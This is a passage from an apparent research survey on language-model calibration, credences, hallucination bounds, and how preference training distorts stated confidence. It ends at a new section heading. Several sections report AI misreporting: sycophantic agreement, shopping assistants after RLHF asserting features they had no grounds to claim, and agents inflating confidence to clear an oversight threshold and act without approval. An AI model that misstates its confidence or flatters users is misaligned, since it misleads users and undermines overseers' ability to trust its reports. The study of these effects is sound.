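Kalai and Vempala's bound implies that a model must hallucinate at least 27% of the time if there are a million training documents, 30% of facts appear only once, miscalibration is 0.02 and there are 100,000 possible hallucinations for every fact. The bound assumes that unseen factoids are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also applies only to some kinds of fact. Half of all posts about people's lunches might describe something that no other post mentions, but a reference usually appears in several places because authors advertise their articles, and sums follow rules that a model can learn. So Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a pretrained model should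 get references or sums wrong, though it may do so for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to other errors by comparing writing with an easier task, that of telling valid responses from invalid ones. Take a set of plausible responses, of which V are valid and E are errors. Build a test in which half the items come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any response to which it gives a probability above 1/E. If it gets a share m of the items wrong, then the share of errors in what it writes is at least:

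2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the share of real text those responses make up.

The proof treats the two possible mistakes separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E, while the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the error's share of what the model writes is at least twice its share of the test. The other mistake is to reject valid responses. Suppose the valid responses that the model rejects make up a share r of real text, and so r/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about r to everything it rejects. At most V/E of that can go to valid responses, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E, and the rest goes to errors.

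A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If the model gets 10% of the test items wrong and δ is 0.01, at least 18% of its answers will be errors. Kalai and colleagues also derive a version of the earlier bound that allows for questions and admissions of ignorance. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

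Training with the log score makes δ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted responses by the same factor and then rescale so that the total is 1, δ is the rate at which the cross-entropy changes as that factor moves away from 1. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training would be likely to find it. Fitting the text well therefore leads to calibration, which in turn leads to errors where the text provides too little information.

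The argument doesn't show that every system must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor predictor of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper published in Nature, concludes that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated.

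δ measures the model against text rather than the truth, so that conclusion is less worrying than it sounds for anyone who wants models to be both calibrated and honest. People who write down a birthday usually know it, and they rarely begin the sentence and then admit, as Kalai and Vempala put it, "actually never mind, I have no idea". A model that did so would predict the text badly, but it could still be perfectly calibrated about birthdays.

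On the definition of honesty used here, a model that produces a falsehood hasn't necessarily lied, although Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model trained only on facts could be said to "lie" when it does so. Suppose a model gives each of 365 possible birthdays the same probability for someone. This forecast expresses its ignorance very well. But the software writes an answer by drawing one date at random, so the user reads a flat assertion that the person was born on 7 March. The model needn't believe otherwise, so it hasn't lied. However, the strictly proper score graded the forecast, which the user never sees, and the answer conveys far more confidence than that forecast did.

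### Four candidates for a credence

To check whether a model is honest, we have to find its credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three common measures of credence and briefly discuss a fourth, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as their example.

| Candidate | How to measure it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
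| Token probability | Ask whether Fincher directed the film, and read off the probability of "Yes" | The wording of the question, and other ways of saying yes |
| Frequency among sampled answers | Ask who directed it 100 times, and count the answers that name Fincher | The settings used to draw the answers |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how confident it is | Chance, and imitation of the way people talk |
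| Internal representation | Train a separate classifier, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations | Anything else that distinguishes the true examples from the false ones |

A model might give the same answer 95 times out of 100 and still say that it is 75% confident in it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating different measures of confidence as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They also report that models fine-tuned to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. If a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer, it is hard to interpret that confidence as a credence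 in the answer.

Even token probabilities can yield several values for a model's credence. Suppose that a model, asked whether Fincher directed the film, gives 0.56 to "Yes", 0.04 to "Sure", 0.15 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.13 to irrelevant words. Its credence might be the 0.56 for "Yes", or the 0.60 for "Yes" and "Sure" together. Or we could count only the affirmative and negative answers, and get 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80.

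Keeling and Street reject all three methods. Counting only "Yes" is arbitrary when "Sure" means the same. Adding up the affirmative answers counts a tendency to say irrelevant things as doubt about Fincher. The third method avoids that problem but discards "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. It is also unclear how a 12% chance of saying "Probably" should count towards a credence. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

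Hofweber and colleagues defend the third method. They leave phrases such as "I am quite sure" out of their definition of credence, because whether such a phrase matches the model's credence is a separate question. This seems right, since nobody could test whether a model expresses its confidence accurately if the expressions helped to define the confidence. But they accept that their definition doesn't work for a model that has learned to lie. This is a serious limitation for a theory of honesty, because if a model's credence is just its tendency to say yes, then a model that reliably says yes to a falsehood believes it and cannot be lying.

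Frequencies among sampled answers depend on the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less predictable, and on rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street think researchers can deal with this by using the temperature from training and excluding no tokens. But they see no reason to expect the frequencies to match credences at all. Someone who was 70% confident that Fincher directed the film would say "Fincher" every time they were asked for a name.

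Keeling and Street consider stated confidence the least trustworthy evidence of a model's credences. The software draws the stated number at random from several it could have produced, and the model learned to talk about confidence by imitating people. A model could even be well calibrated because it imitates a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street therefore argue that honesty requires more than calibrated outputs, and that researchers who want honest models must mean it literally when they say that a model has credences.

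Whether models have credences is, in their view, an open question. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a simulated space and then describing it. Probes of a model's activations can also distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, so the activations contain some information about truth. But that information might not function as a belief, and if it does, the belief might not come in degrees.

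### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to the common objection that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts sequences. They think this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but we track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps us reproduce. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

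Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that a pretrained model has beliefs, on the grounds that its internal states are meant to predict text rather than to be true. The disagreement is partly about the word "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein's approach seems more useful for honesty. If some internal state tracks whether a claim is true and helps determine what the model says, we would want to know when the model's answers contradict it, whatever pretraining was for.

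The usual way to elicit a person's credence is to pay her according to a strictly proper scoring rule. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They suggest looking inside the model instead, and propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like.

The representation should be accurate, meaning mostly right about things the model ought to know. This condition is too easy to satisfy on its own. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth very well, but their examples included no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Even a better set of examples might not separate truth from, say, what most Westerners believe,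 because researchers can only use claims whose truth is settled.

The representation should be coherent, meaning that it roughly obeys the laws of probability, works for combinations of claims, and stays the same when someone rephrases a claim. Researchers can check this even for claims that nobody can settle, such as the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But many things other than belief are also coherent, including what is true in a novel.

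**Uniformity** requires that the same decoding method work for every subject. The evidence on this is somewhat unfavorable. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better tools might make easier to meet. Uniformity matters a great deal for honesty because we most need to know what a model believes in areas where we can't check the answers.

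**Use.** The representation should affect what the model says in the way a belief would. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, altering the activations while the model judged whether statements were true. For most tasks, though, nobody knows enough about how the model works to predict what a change of belief should do. A model that aims to deceive also needs true beliefs, but would use them very differently from an honest one.

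*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin 2026) tests something close to whether a model uses its credences, without looking inside the model. It infers a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and checks whether this predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions succeed for highly capable models, and predictability generally rises with capability. This is good reason to think such models have something that works like a credence. But the method can't reveal a belief that the model consistently conceals.

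Even if a pretrained model has belief-like states, it is not obvious that they should be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms apply to people because people learn from a world without contradictions. A pretrained model learns from texts that contradict each other, and if it learns them well, it will be incoherent too.

In the Great Wall example, suppose that 80% of written answers to "Is the wall visible from the Moon?" are "yes", and so are 50% of the answers to "Is the wall invisible from the Moon?", perhaps because skeptics are more likely to ask it that way. The best predictor of the text gives 0.8 and 0.5. As credences about the wall, these add up to 1.3, and credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would dominate them. But a model that made this correction would predict the text less well. The dominance theorem applies only to scores that measure how far credences are from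 the truth about the wall, and pretraining doesn't use such a score.

Hofweber and colleagues think that coherence norms apply to a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, because its internal states then have the function of being true. They would say much the same of a model that learns from a camera, or from text that its developers chose because it was true, but not of one trained on text that merely happened to be true. A skeptic could reply that the people who rate a model's answers reward what they believe is true, a problem Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.

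### Calibration over meanings

Developers now publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The older GPT-4 report showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made it less so.

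Multiple choice is an easy case because the whole answer is a single token, such as "B". In ordinary prose, different strings can express the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Calibration over tokens also doesn't guarantee much about meaning. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old models that predicted each word from the previous two, which were naturally calibrated over tokens but mostly wrote gibberish.

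Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration over the meanings of answers. They showed each model five sample questions with answers, followed by a new question, and drew 50 responses. They then grouped the responses by meaning, in many cases with the help of another language model. If 35 of the 50 responses meant Paris, they took the model's answer to be Paris and its confidence to be 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

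Nearly all the pretrained models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can answer few questions correctly and still give its answers probabilities that match how often they are right.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the log score. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting every way of phrasing it, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its expected log loss on whether that answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673 by moving ten percentage points to other answers. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining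 finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

How easily a model can learn an improvement depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has given any answer. It can do this only if it can already predict how likely it is to answer "Paris". To test this idea, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well tended to be better calibrated.

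The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, since the model usually can't predict what answer its reasoning will produce. In the experiments, pretrained models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but the model often gave other answers in a sizable share of its attempts. In such cases, an answer's frequency may reflect how often the model makes reasoning errors more than how much it doubts the result.

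These findings supply part of what Keeling and Street thought was missing: a reason for the frequencies of sampled answers to carry information about confidence. They don't show that the frequencies are credences. The theorem is about agreement with the reference answers, whether or not those are true. The questions in these tests had correct reference answers, so the likely continuation was also the true one. If an answer key repeated popular mistakes, a model trained on similar text could be perfectly calibrated against it and still be wrong about the Great Wall.

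### How coherent are the probabilities?

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports how far models' probabilities for a statement and its negation are from summing to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, the gap was 0.293 using first-token probabilities and 0.122 using stated confidence. For Jev, a system that returns probabilities directly for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it was 0.064. When Jev was given three mutually exclusive options, one of which had to be true, the sum of its probabilities exceeded 1 by 0.14.

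As with the farmer's credences, correcting such a pair of probabilities reduces its summed Brier loss whatever the truth, by d²/2 if the pair is off by d. The reduction is about 0.043 for a pair that is off by 0.293 and about 0.007 for one that is off by 0.122. If Qwen's credences are its first-token probabilities, it could become noticeably more accurate without learning anything, but if they are its stated confidences, it has much less to gain. Qwen looks much more coherent by one measure than by the other, so we can't say how nearly Premise 1 holds without first deciding which measure to trust.

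In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied internal representations in 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to classify statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", as true, false or neither. They calculated how much the resulting probabilities would have to change to become coherent. The median adjustment ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across the three subjects, although few sets of probabilities were exactly coherent.

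This looks much better than the result for Qwen's first tokens, but the two are not directly comparable. Dies and colleagues' probabilities for true, false and neither always add up to 1, and they test only two statements and one conditional at a time. They also use a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be true than P itself, whereas the farmer's credence in rain rightly rises from 0.6 to 0.8 given a low barometer. The researchers had trained and calibrated the probes on labeled examples, so some of the coherence may come from the probes. The main results also come from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they don't show how much of the coherence pretraining produced.

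Dies and colleagues also measured the stability of models' beliefs, which a single probability doesn't capture. They call a belief stable to the extent that its probability stays high given each of the other statements that the model doesn't reject. For example, a model may give equally high probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo may be less stable because it doesn't reject "Oslo is in Sweden". Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities and 0.71 for medicines, and a belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. When they repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, in 83% of the combinations of model and subject the less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities. So even if a model accurately reports 90% credence in each of two claims, its report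 doesn't show whether one would shift much more readily than the other when challenged.

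## Where does training on human preferences depart from accuracy?

After pretraining fits a model's probabilities to human-written text, RLHF shifts them toward answers that people prefer. This casts doubt on two premises of the argument for honest models. Premise 4 requires a scorer who knows the truth, but the people who rate answers often don't. Premise 2 requires that a strictly proper score be the only part of the reward that depends on the report, but people also reward helpfulness, tact and a confident tone. Even if raters never made a mistake, the usual training objective would distort a calibrated model's probabilities.

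### Predicting what raters prefer

The reward model gives each answer a number r, its reward. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two rewards into a forecast of the rater's choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward 1.39 higher for A gives A a probability of 80%. Developers train the reward model by applying the log score to these forecasts, so it does best when they match how often raters choose each option.

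If 80% of raters prefer the false answer that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon to the true answer that it isn't, a perfectly trained reward model will give the false answer a reward 1.39 higher. This difference accurately predicts which answer raters will prefer, but it doesn't measure whether that answer is true.

Truth does affect the reward when raters recognize it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often reward models encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people whether or not they are right. The researchers took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the responses with publicly available reward models. Corrections usually earned the higher average reward, but agreement did on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

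### From rewards to probabilities

Next, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. If reward were all that counted, the best model would give the highest-scoring answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize:

average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the starting model)

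The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. The penalty is meant to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward model, not to protect calibration. Exploiting those flaws can lead models to repeat themselves, switch languages, or write readable mathematics with absurd answers.

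The model that maximizes this objective has a simple form. For each answer y:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute the formula into the objective, which then equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of the new model from the distribution just described. Z doesn't depend on the new model, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions match.

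In the case most favorable to honesty, a starting model gives two answers to a question with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which are exactly their chances of being right. The rewards for the two answers are also 0.6 and 0.4.

| β | New probability of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 1 |

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds on the first answer by e², or about 7.4. The model started out calibrated and received no false information, yet it ends up assigning a probability of 0.92 to an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right. A calibrated starting model stays calibrated under this objective only if every answer earns the same reward, in which case training doesn't change the model.

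The new model gives the right answer 58% of the time, up from 52%, because it gives the more likely answer more often. A person who was 60% sure would name the more likely answer every time, and we wouldn't call that dishonest. But the user loses the information in the model's probabilities. As a forecast of whether the first answer is right, 0.92 has an expected Brier loss of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for 0.6.

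The distortion can be much larger when the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that training then raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally probable, then with β at 0.1 the best-scoring model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. A good starting model offers little protection. If it gave "visible from the Moon" a probability of only 5%, the same preferences would still raise this to 99.998%.

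These are properties of the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), only approximates it. The optimum also needn't be overconfident. Whether it is more concentrated than the desired distribution depends on the reward, the starting model and the target, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). If the first answer's true chance of being right had been 0.92, the same training would have corrected an underconfident model, but only by luck, because the objective doesn't compare the model's probabilities with how often it is right.

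Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead, which does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(y) = β ln (new probability of y ÷ starting probability of y) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. If the preference model is correct, the optimum is the same as before.

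DPO therefore trains the language model itself with a strictly proper score. But the score elicits a forecast of what raters will choose, which the model has to express through the probabilities of its answers. With β at 0.1, the model must multiply the odds of giving A rather than B by about a million to forecast that 80% of raters will prefer A. So a moderate, well-calibrated forecast about raters makes the model almost certain to give A rather than B.

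The penalty keeps the model's answers both probable under the starting model and varied. As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues propose weighting these two effects separately. When the weight on variety is 1, an answer that 80% of raters prefer gets a probability of about 80%, apart from the influence of the starting model. They describe the result as a proper scoring rule, which is correct with respect to raters' preferences. In the Great Wall example, a model trained this way would say "visible" about 80% of the time, roughly as often as it did after pretraining.

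### Adding a bonus to a proper score

A developer might hope to have it both ways by asking the model for a probability, scoring that probability against the truth, and rewarding whatever else people want on top. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out what the extra reward does. Suppose the model loses w times the Brier loss and gains a bonus of v times its report. For a credence of p, the best report is:

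p + v ÷ 2w

With v/w at 0.2, as in the earlier example of a bonus for sounding confident, a credence of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.7.

Even a tiny bonus has some effect, because small exaggerations barely worsen the expected value of a proper score. Raising the report from 0.60 to 0.61 adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss, while the bonus increases by 0.002. The added loss grows with the square of the exaggeration and the bonus grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always improves the total. Lovén and colleagues show that the same holds for strictly proper scores in general. A smooth bonus leaves the score strictly proper only if it is the same for every report.

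The choice of score affects how far the report moves. Under the log score, the same bonus would raise a report from 0.6 to about 0.65, or from 0.95 to about 0.96. Under the Brier score, it would raise a report from 0.95 to 1.

A bonus proportional to the report does limited harm if the reader knows about it, because the reader can subtract 0.1 from the report to recover the model's credence. This doesn't work for a report of 1, which the model gives for every credence of 0.9 or more.

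Models do something very similar when a prompt gives them a stake. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, told eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it to someone who would choose an action. The recipient wanted the action to match the number, but the model's payoff was highest if the action exceeded the number by a fixed amount b, such as 0.12. If the recipient takes the message at face value, this payoff is equivalent to a negative Brier loss plus a bonus of 2b times the report, so the model does best by reporting the true number plus b.

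The models reported the true number plus their bias, b. When b was zero, they gave the number exactly. When b was 0.01, their reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus 0.01 in 99.5% of cases. Telling them that honesty was important made almost no difference. Game theory predicts much less informative reports, because a recipient who knows about the bias will discount the message. In the most informative equilibrium with b at 0.12, the sender reveals only which of two intervals contains the number. The models revealed far more than this, and their exaggeration gained them nothing because a recipient could subtract b.

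The researchers wrote the bias into the prompt, so the experiment shows how models act on a stake they have been given. It does not show whether RLHF gives them one, so preference training should not be blamed for this result.

A threshold does more harm than a steady bonus. Suppose an AI agent may act alone only if it reports at least 80% confidence of success, and it values being allowed to act as much as a 0.04 reduction in Brier loss. Inflating its report from p to 0.8 raises its expected Brier loss by (0.8 − p)², which is less than 0.04 when p is between 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with a credence of 0.65 and one with a credence of 0.75 will therefore both report 0.8, and subtracting a correction from their reports cannot distinguish them.

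The overseer can compensate by setting the threshold higher than the credence they require. To approve only credences of at least 0.7, they should set the threshold at 0.9 if an agent with a credence below 0.7 would lose more by inflating its report to 0.9 than it would gain from permission. The overseer then approves the right tasks, but agents with credences between 0.7 and 0.9 all report 0.9. Raising the threshold works only if permission is worth the same for every task and no more than 0.09. Above 0.09, some agents with credences below 0.7 gain by reporting 1, and the threshold can't be set any higher than that.

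Lovén and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once if some of its best actions are too unreliable to pass the threshold honestly. It can have any two of these properties. For example, an agent that always picks the most useful action and reports its credence sincerely will sometimes have to wait for permission.

They drew up to 32 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to each of 100 problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. For each problem, they selected the answer with the best total of Brier score and a bonus, which an answer earned if its confidence reached a threshold. The experiment had 540 configurations, which varied the size of the bonus, the threshold, the number of answers to choose from and the random seed.

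Without a bonus, selecting the best of 32 answers halved the Brier loss compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the loss was 41% higher than with no bonus. The confidences also clustered just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. With a threshold of 0.7, on problems the model got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of answers taken without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

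The experiment by Lovén and colleagues confirms that the rewards work as calculated, but it can't show that a model in training would learn to exaggerate its confidence. It rewarded confidence above a threshold and then found more answers there, which is not very surprising. The researchers didn't train a model but selected among finished answers, knowing which were correct. They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, because when they had the model state its confidence, 93% of the selected answers claimed 100% and the rest claimed 95%.

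Whether training leads to the inflated report depends on the shape of the bonus. If the bonus rises smoothly with the report, reporting slightly more than the honest value increases the reward, so an algorithm that makes small improvements will move in that direction. If the bonus has a sharp threshold at 0.8, a model that reports 0.6 gains nothing by moving to 0.65 and loses a little accuracy. It may stay honest unless its reports vary enough for some to land above the threshold by chance. Reports normally vary at random in reinforcement learning, so a sharp threshold gives little protection against inflated reports.

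### Calibration after preference training

Ordinary RLHF and DPO lack even the Brier term. Lovén and colleagues point out that if raters favor confident answers, no part of the objective depends on whether that confidence matches the truth. The penalty for diverging from the starting model helps somewhat if that model is well calibrated, because it limits how far the new one can drift. It helps less when developers train in rounds and use the latest model as each new starting point.

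GPT-4's loss of calibration is the best-known case, but that model dates from 2023. Recent reports on leading models don't include calibration results, so the newer evidence comes from small open models, and it is mixed.

Slocum and colleagues applied DPO to a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other common misconceptions. DPO made the model's calibration much worse. When they repeated the training with more weight on variety, calibration improved until it was better than the starting model's, and accuracy stayed about the same. Since the preference data hadn't changed, the form of the objective probably caused much of the overconfidence. This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from a single small model.

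Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration by rewarding the model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, penalizing it for contradicting them, and rewarding it further for using words that express certainty. Its calibration error on 1,000 ordinary exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103. That difference is well within the range of chance, so calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title.

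One possible explanation is that the training was short, since at first the model still corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. The training may also have taught the model to agree with people who are wrong without changing the probabilities it assigns to answers on exam questions. In that case, a calibration test on plain questions would miss the problem.

### The charge of indifference to truth

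Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a gap of this kind. They studied two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the immediate satisfaction of shoppers. Each model played a shopping assistant, and the user wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. For the larger model, Llama-3-8b, they recorded how often it claimed that the feature was there:

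| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The satisfaction ratings went up sharply. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating.

Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and took the probability of the first token as their belief. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between what a model believes and what it claims. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely (or reverse them, as a consistent liar's would), and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The models' beliefs had changed much less than their claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude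 that RLHF had made the models "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had confused them about it.

This measure of belief, like the one in the MASK benchmark, is itself only a model output. Whether or not it captures what the model believes, it matters to users when a model gives one answer in a neutral test and another to a customer.

The name of the index comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF makes models bullshitters in this sense. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may tell a user that a package should arrive in three to five business days. According to DeVilling, raters like complete, fluent answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so the fault lies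 in training that rewards the appearance of knowledge rather than in any intention to deceive.

DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in the reward. If raters prefer true answers even slightly more often than false ones, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the true answers a higher reward, and a small β magnifies the difference. The reward models in the sycophancy study favored correcting the user on most prompts. Even after training aimed purely at satisfaction, Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant claimed that a product had a feature less often when the feature was missing than when it was real. A fairer claim is that RLHF rewards truth only where raters can see it. In the shopping experiment, false assurance increased most when the assistant had no information.

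The shopping assistant is also an extreme case. Half-truths and unsupported claims both rose by more than 55 percentage points in that experiment. In a broader test of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF raised the frequency of empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and misleading half-truths by 8 to 10 points each.

Half-truths can pass a fact-check. An assistant might say that a fund has had strong returns and leave out the high risk. Every statement is true, so a score that grades each one against the facts would not penalize the omission. Yet after RLHF, half-truths were the most damaging of the four habits, and they harmed people's purchases almost twice as much as before.

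### The case for using preferences

Much of what people want from a language model has no truth value. Developers can't grade a wedding speech with the Brier score, and a list of accurate statements may not help someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis. Good advice depends partly on which truths the adviser mentions first and how gently. An obvious way to teach a model this is to ask people which answers they prefer.

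Tact does not have to conflict with a proper score. A bonus for tact distorts the model's report only if the bonus changes with the report, as it would if raters found 90% more helpful than 60%. If they reward a kind explanation by the same amount whichever figure the model gives, the best report is still the model's credence. Developers could test a reward model for this by holding the content and tone of an answer fixed, varying only the confidence it expresses, and checking whether the reward changes.

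Another option is to keep prediction and preference apart. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways to build a system for someone who minds some mistakes more than others. Suppose that missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. A developer could train the system on a strictly proper score and tell doctors to treat anyone whose probability of disease is at least 0.2. Or they could weight the training loss four to one, so that the system reports 0.5 when the probability is 0.2, and tell doctors to treat at 0.5.

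If the system learned perfectly, the two designs would lead to the same treatments. But the weights also affect what the system learns. Developers usually add terms that discourage extreme outputs, and combined with the weights, these terms can blur the distinction between patients just above and just below the line. No later adjustment can restore that distinction. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training on a proper score and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good for every decision that someone might use the predictions for. Some choices of weights violate those conditions.

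Gans treats RLHF as building preferences into the model. RLHF does well when everyone wants the same thing and the reward captures it, but it makes the model less adaptable when people's aims differ or change, and it can magnify errors in the reward. Gans also allows that building preferences in can be better for people who find probabilities hard to use, as many chatbot users do. For example, someone who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat wants to be told not to eat it, and may not know what to do with a probability of 0.93.

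Lovén and colleagues suggest separating the two within one system. One model chooses the action or writes the answer, and a second model, trained only on the Brier score, states the confidence. Approval plays no part in the second model's training, so it isn't rewarded for exaggerating. However, it needs access to all the relevant information the first model has. If its estimates are slightly off, it will let through some tasks that it should have stopped, even when its average score is excellent.

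Developers could also teach raters to value calibration. DeVilling recommends training them to penalize claims that a model has no grounds for, and to treat admitting uncertainty as part of being helpful. This could work well for the claim that a package will arrive in "three to five business days", because a rater can see that the model has no shipping records. Users may resist this, however. Lovén and colleagues cite a study of 3,075 people in which most came to prefer a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood.

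When even willing raters can't answer a question themselves, they can see that a response expresses doubt but can't judge whether it expresses the right amount. If they reward all expressions of doubt, they create another bonus that depends on the report, and the model will do best to understate its confidence. A rater can't judge from a single comparison whether "70% sure" was right. Someone has to check many such answers and count how many were correct.

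## How should a reward treat a model's stated confidence?

Software can check the answers to many questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, so the scorer has access to the truth, as Premise 4 requires. The developer still has to decide how many points to give for a right answer, a wrong answer, an "I don't know" and a stated confidence. Some natural choices work badly, including one that is strictly proper.

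### Right-or-wrong grading

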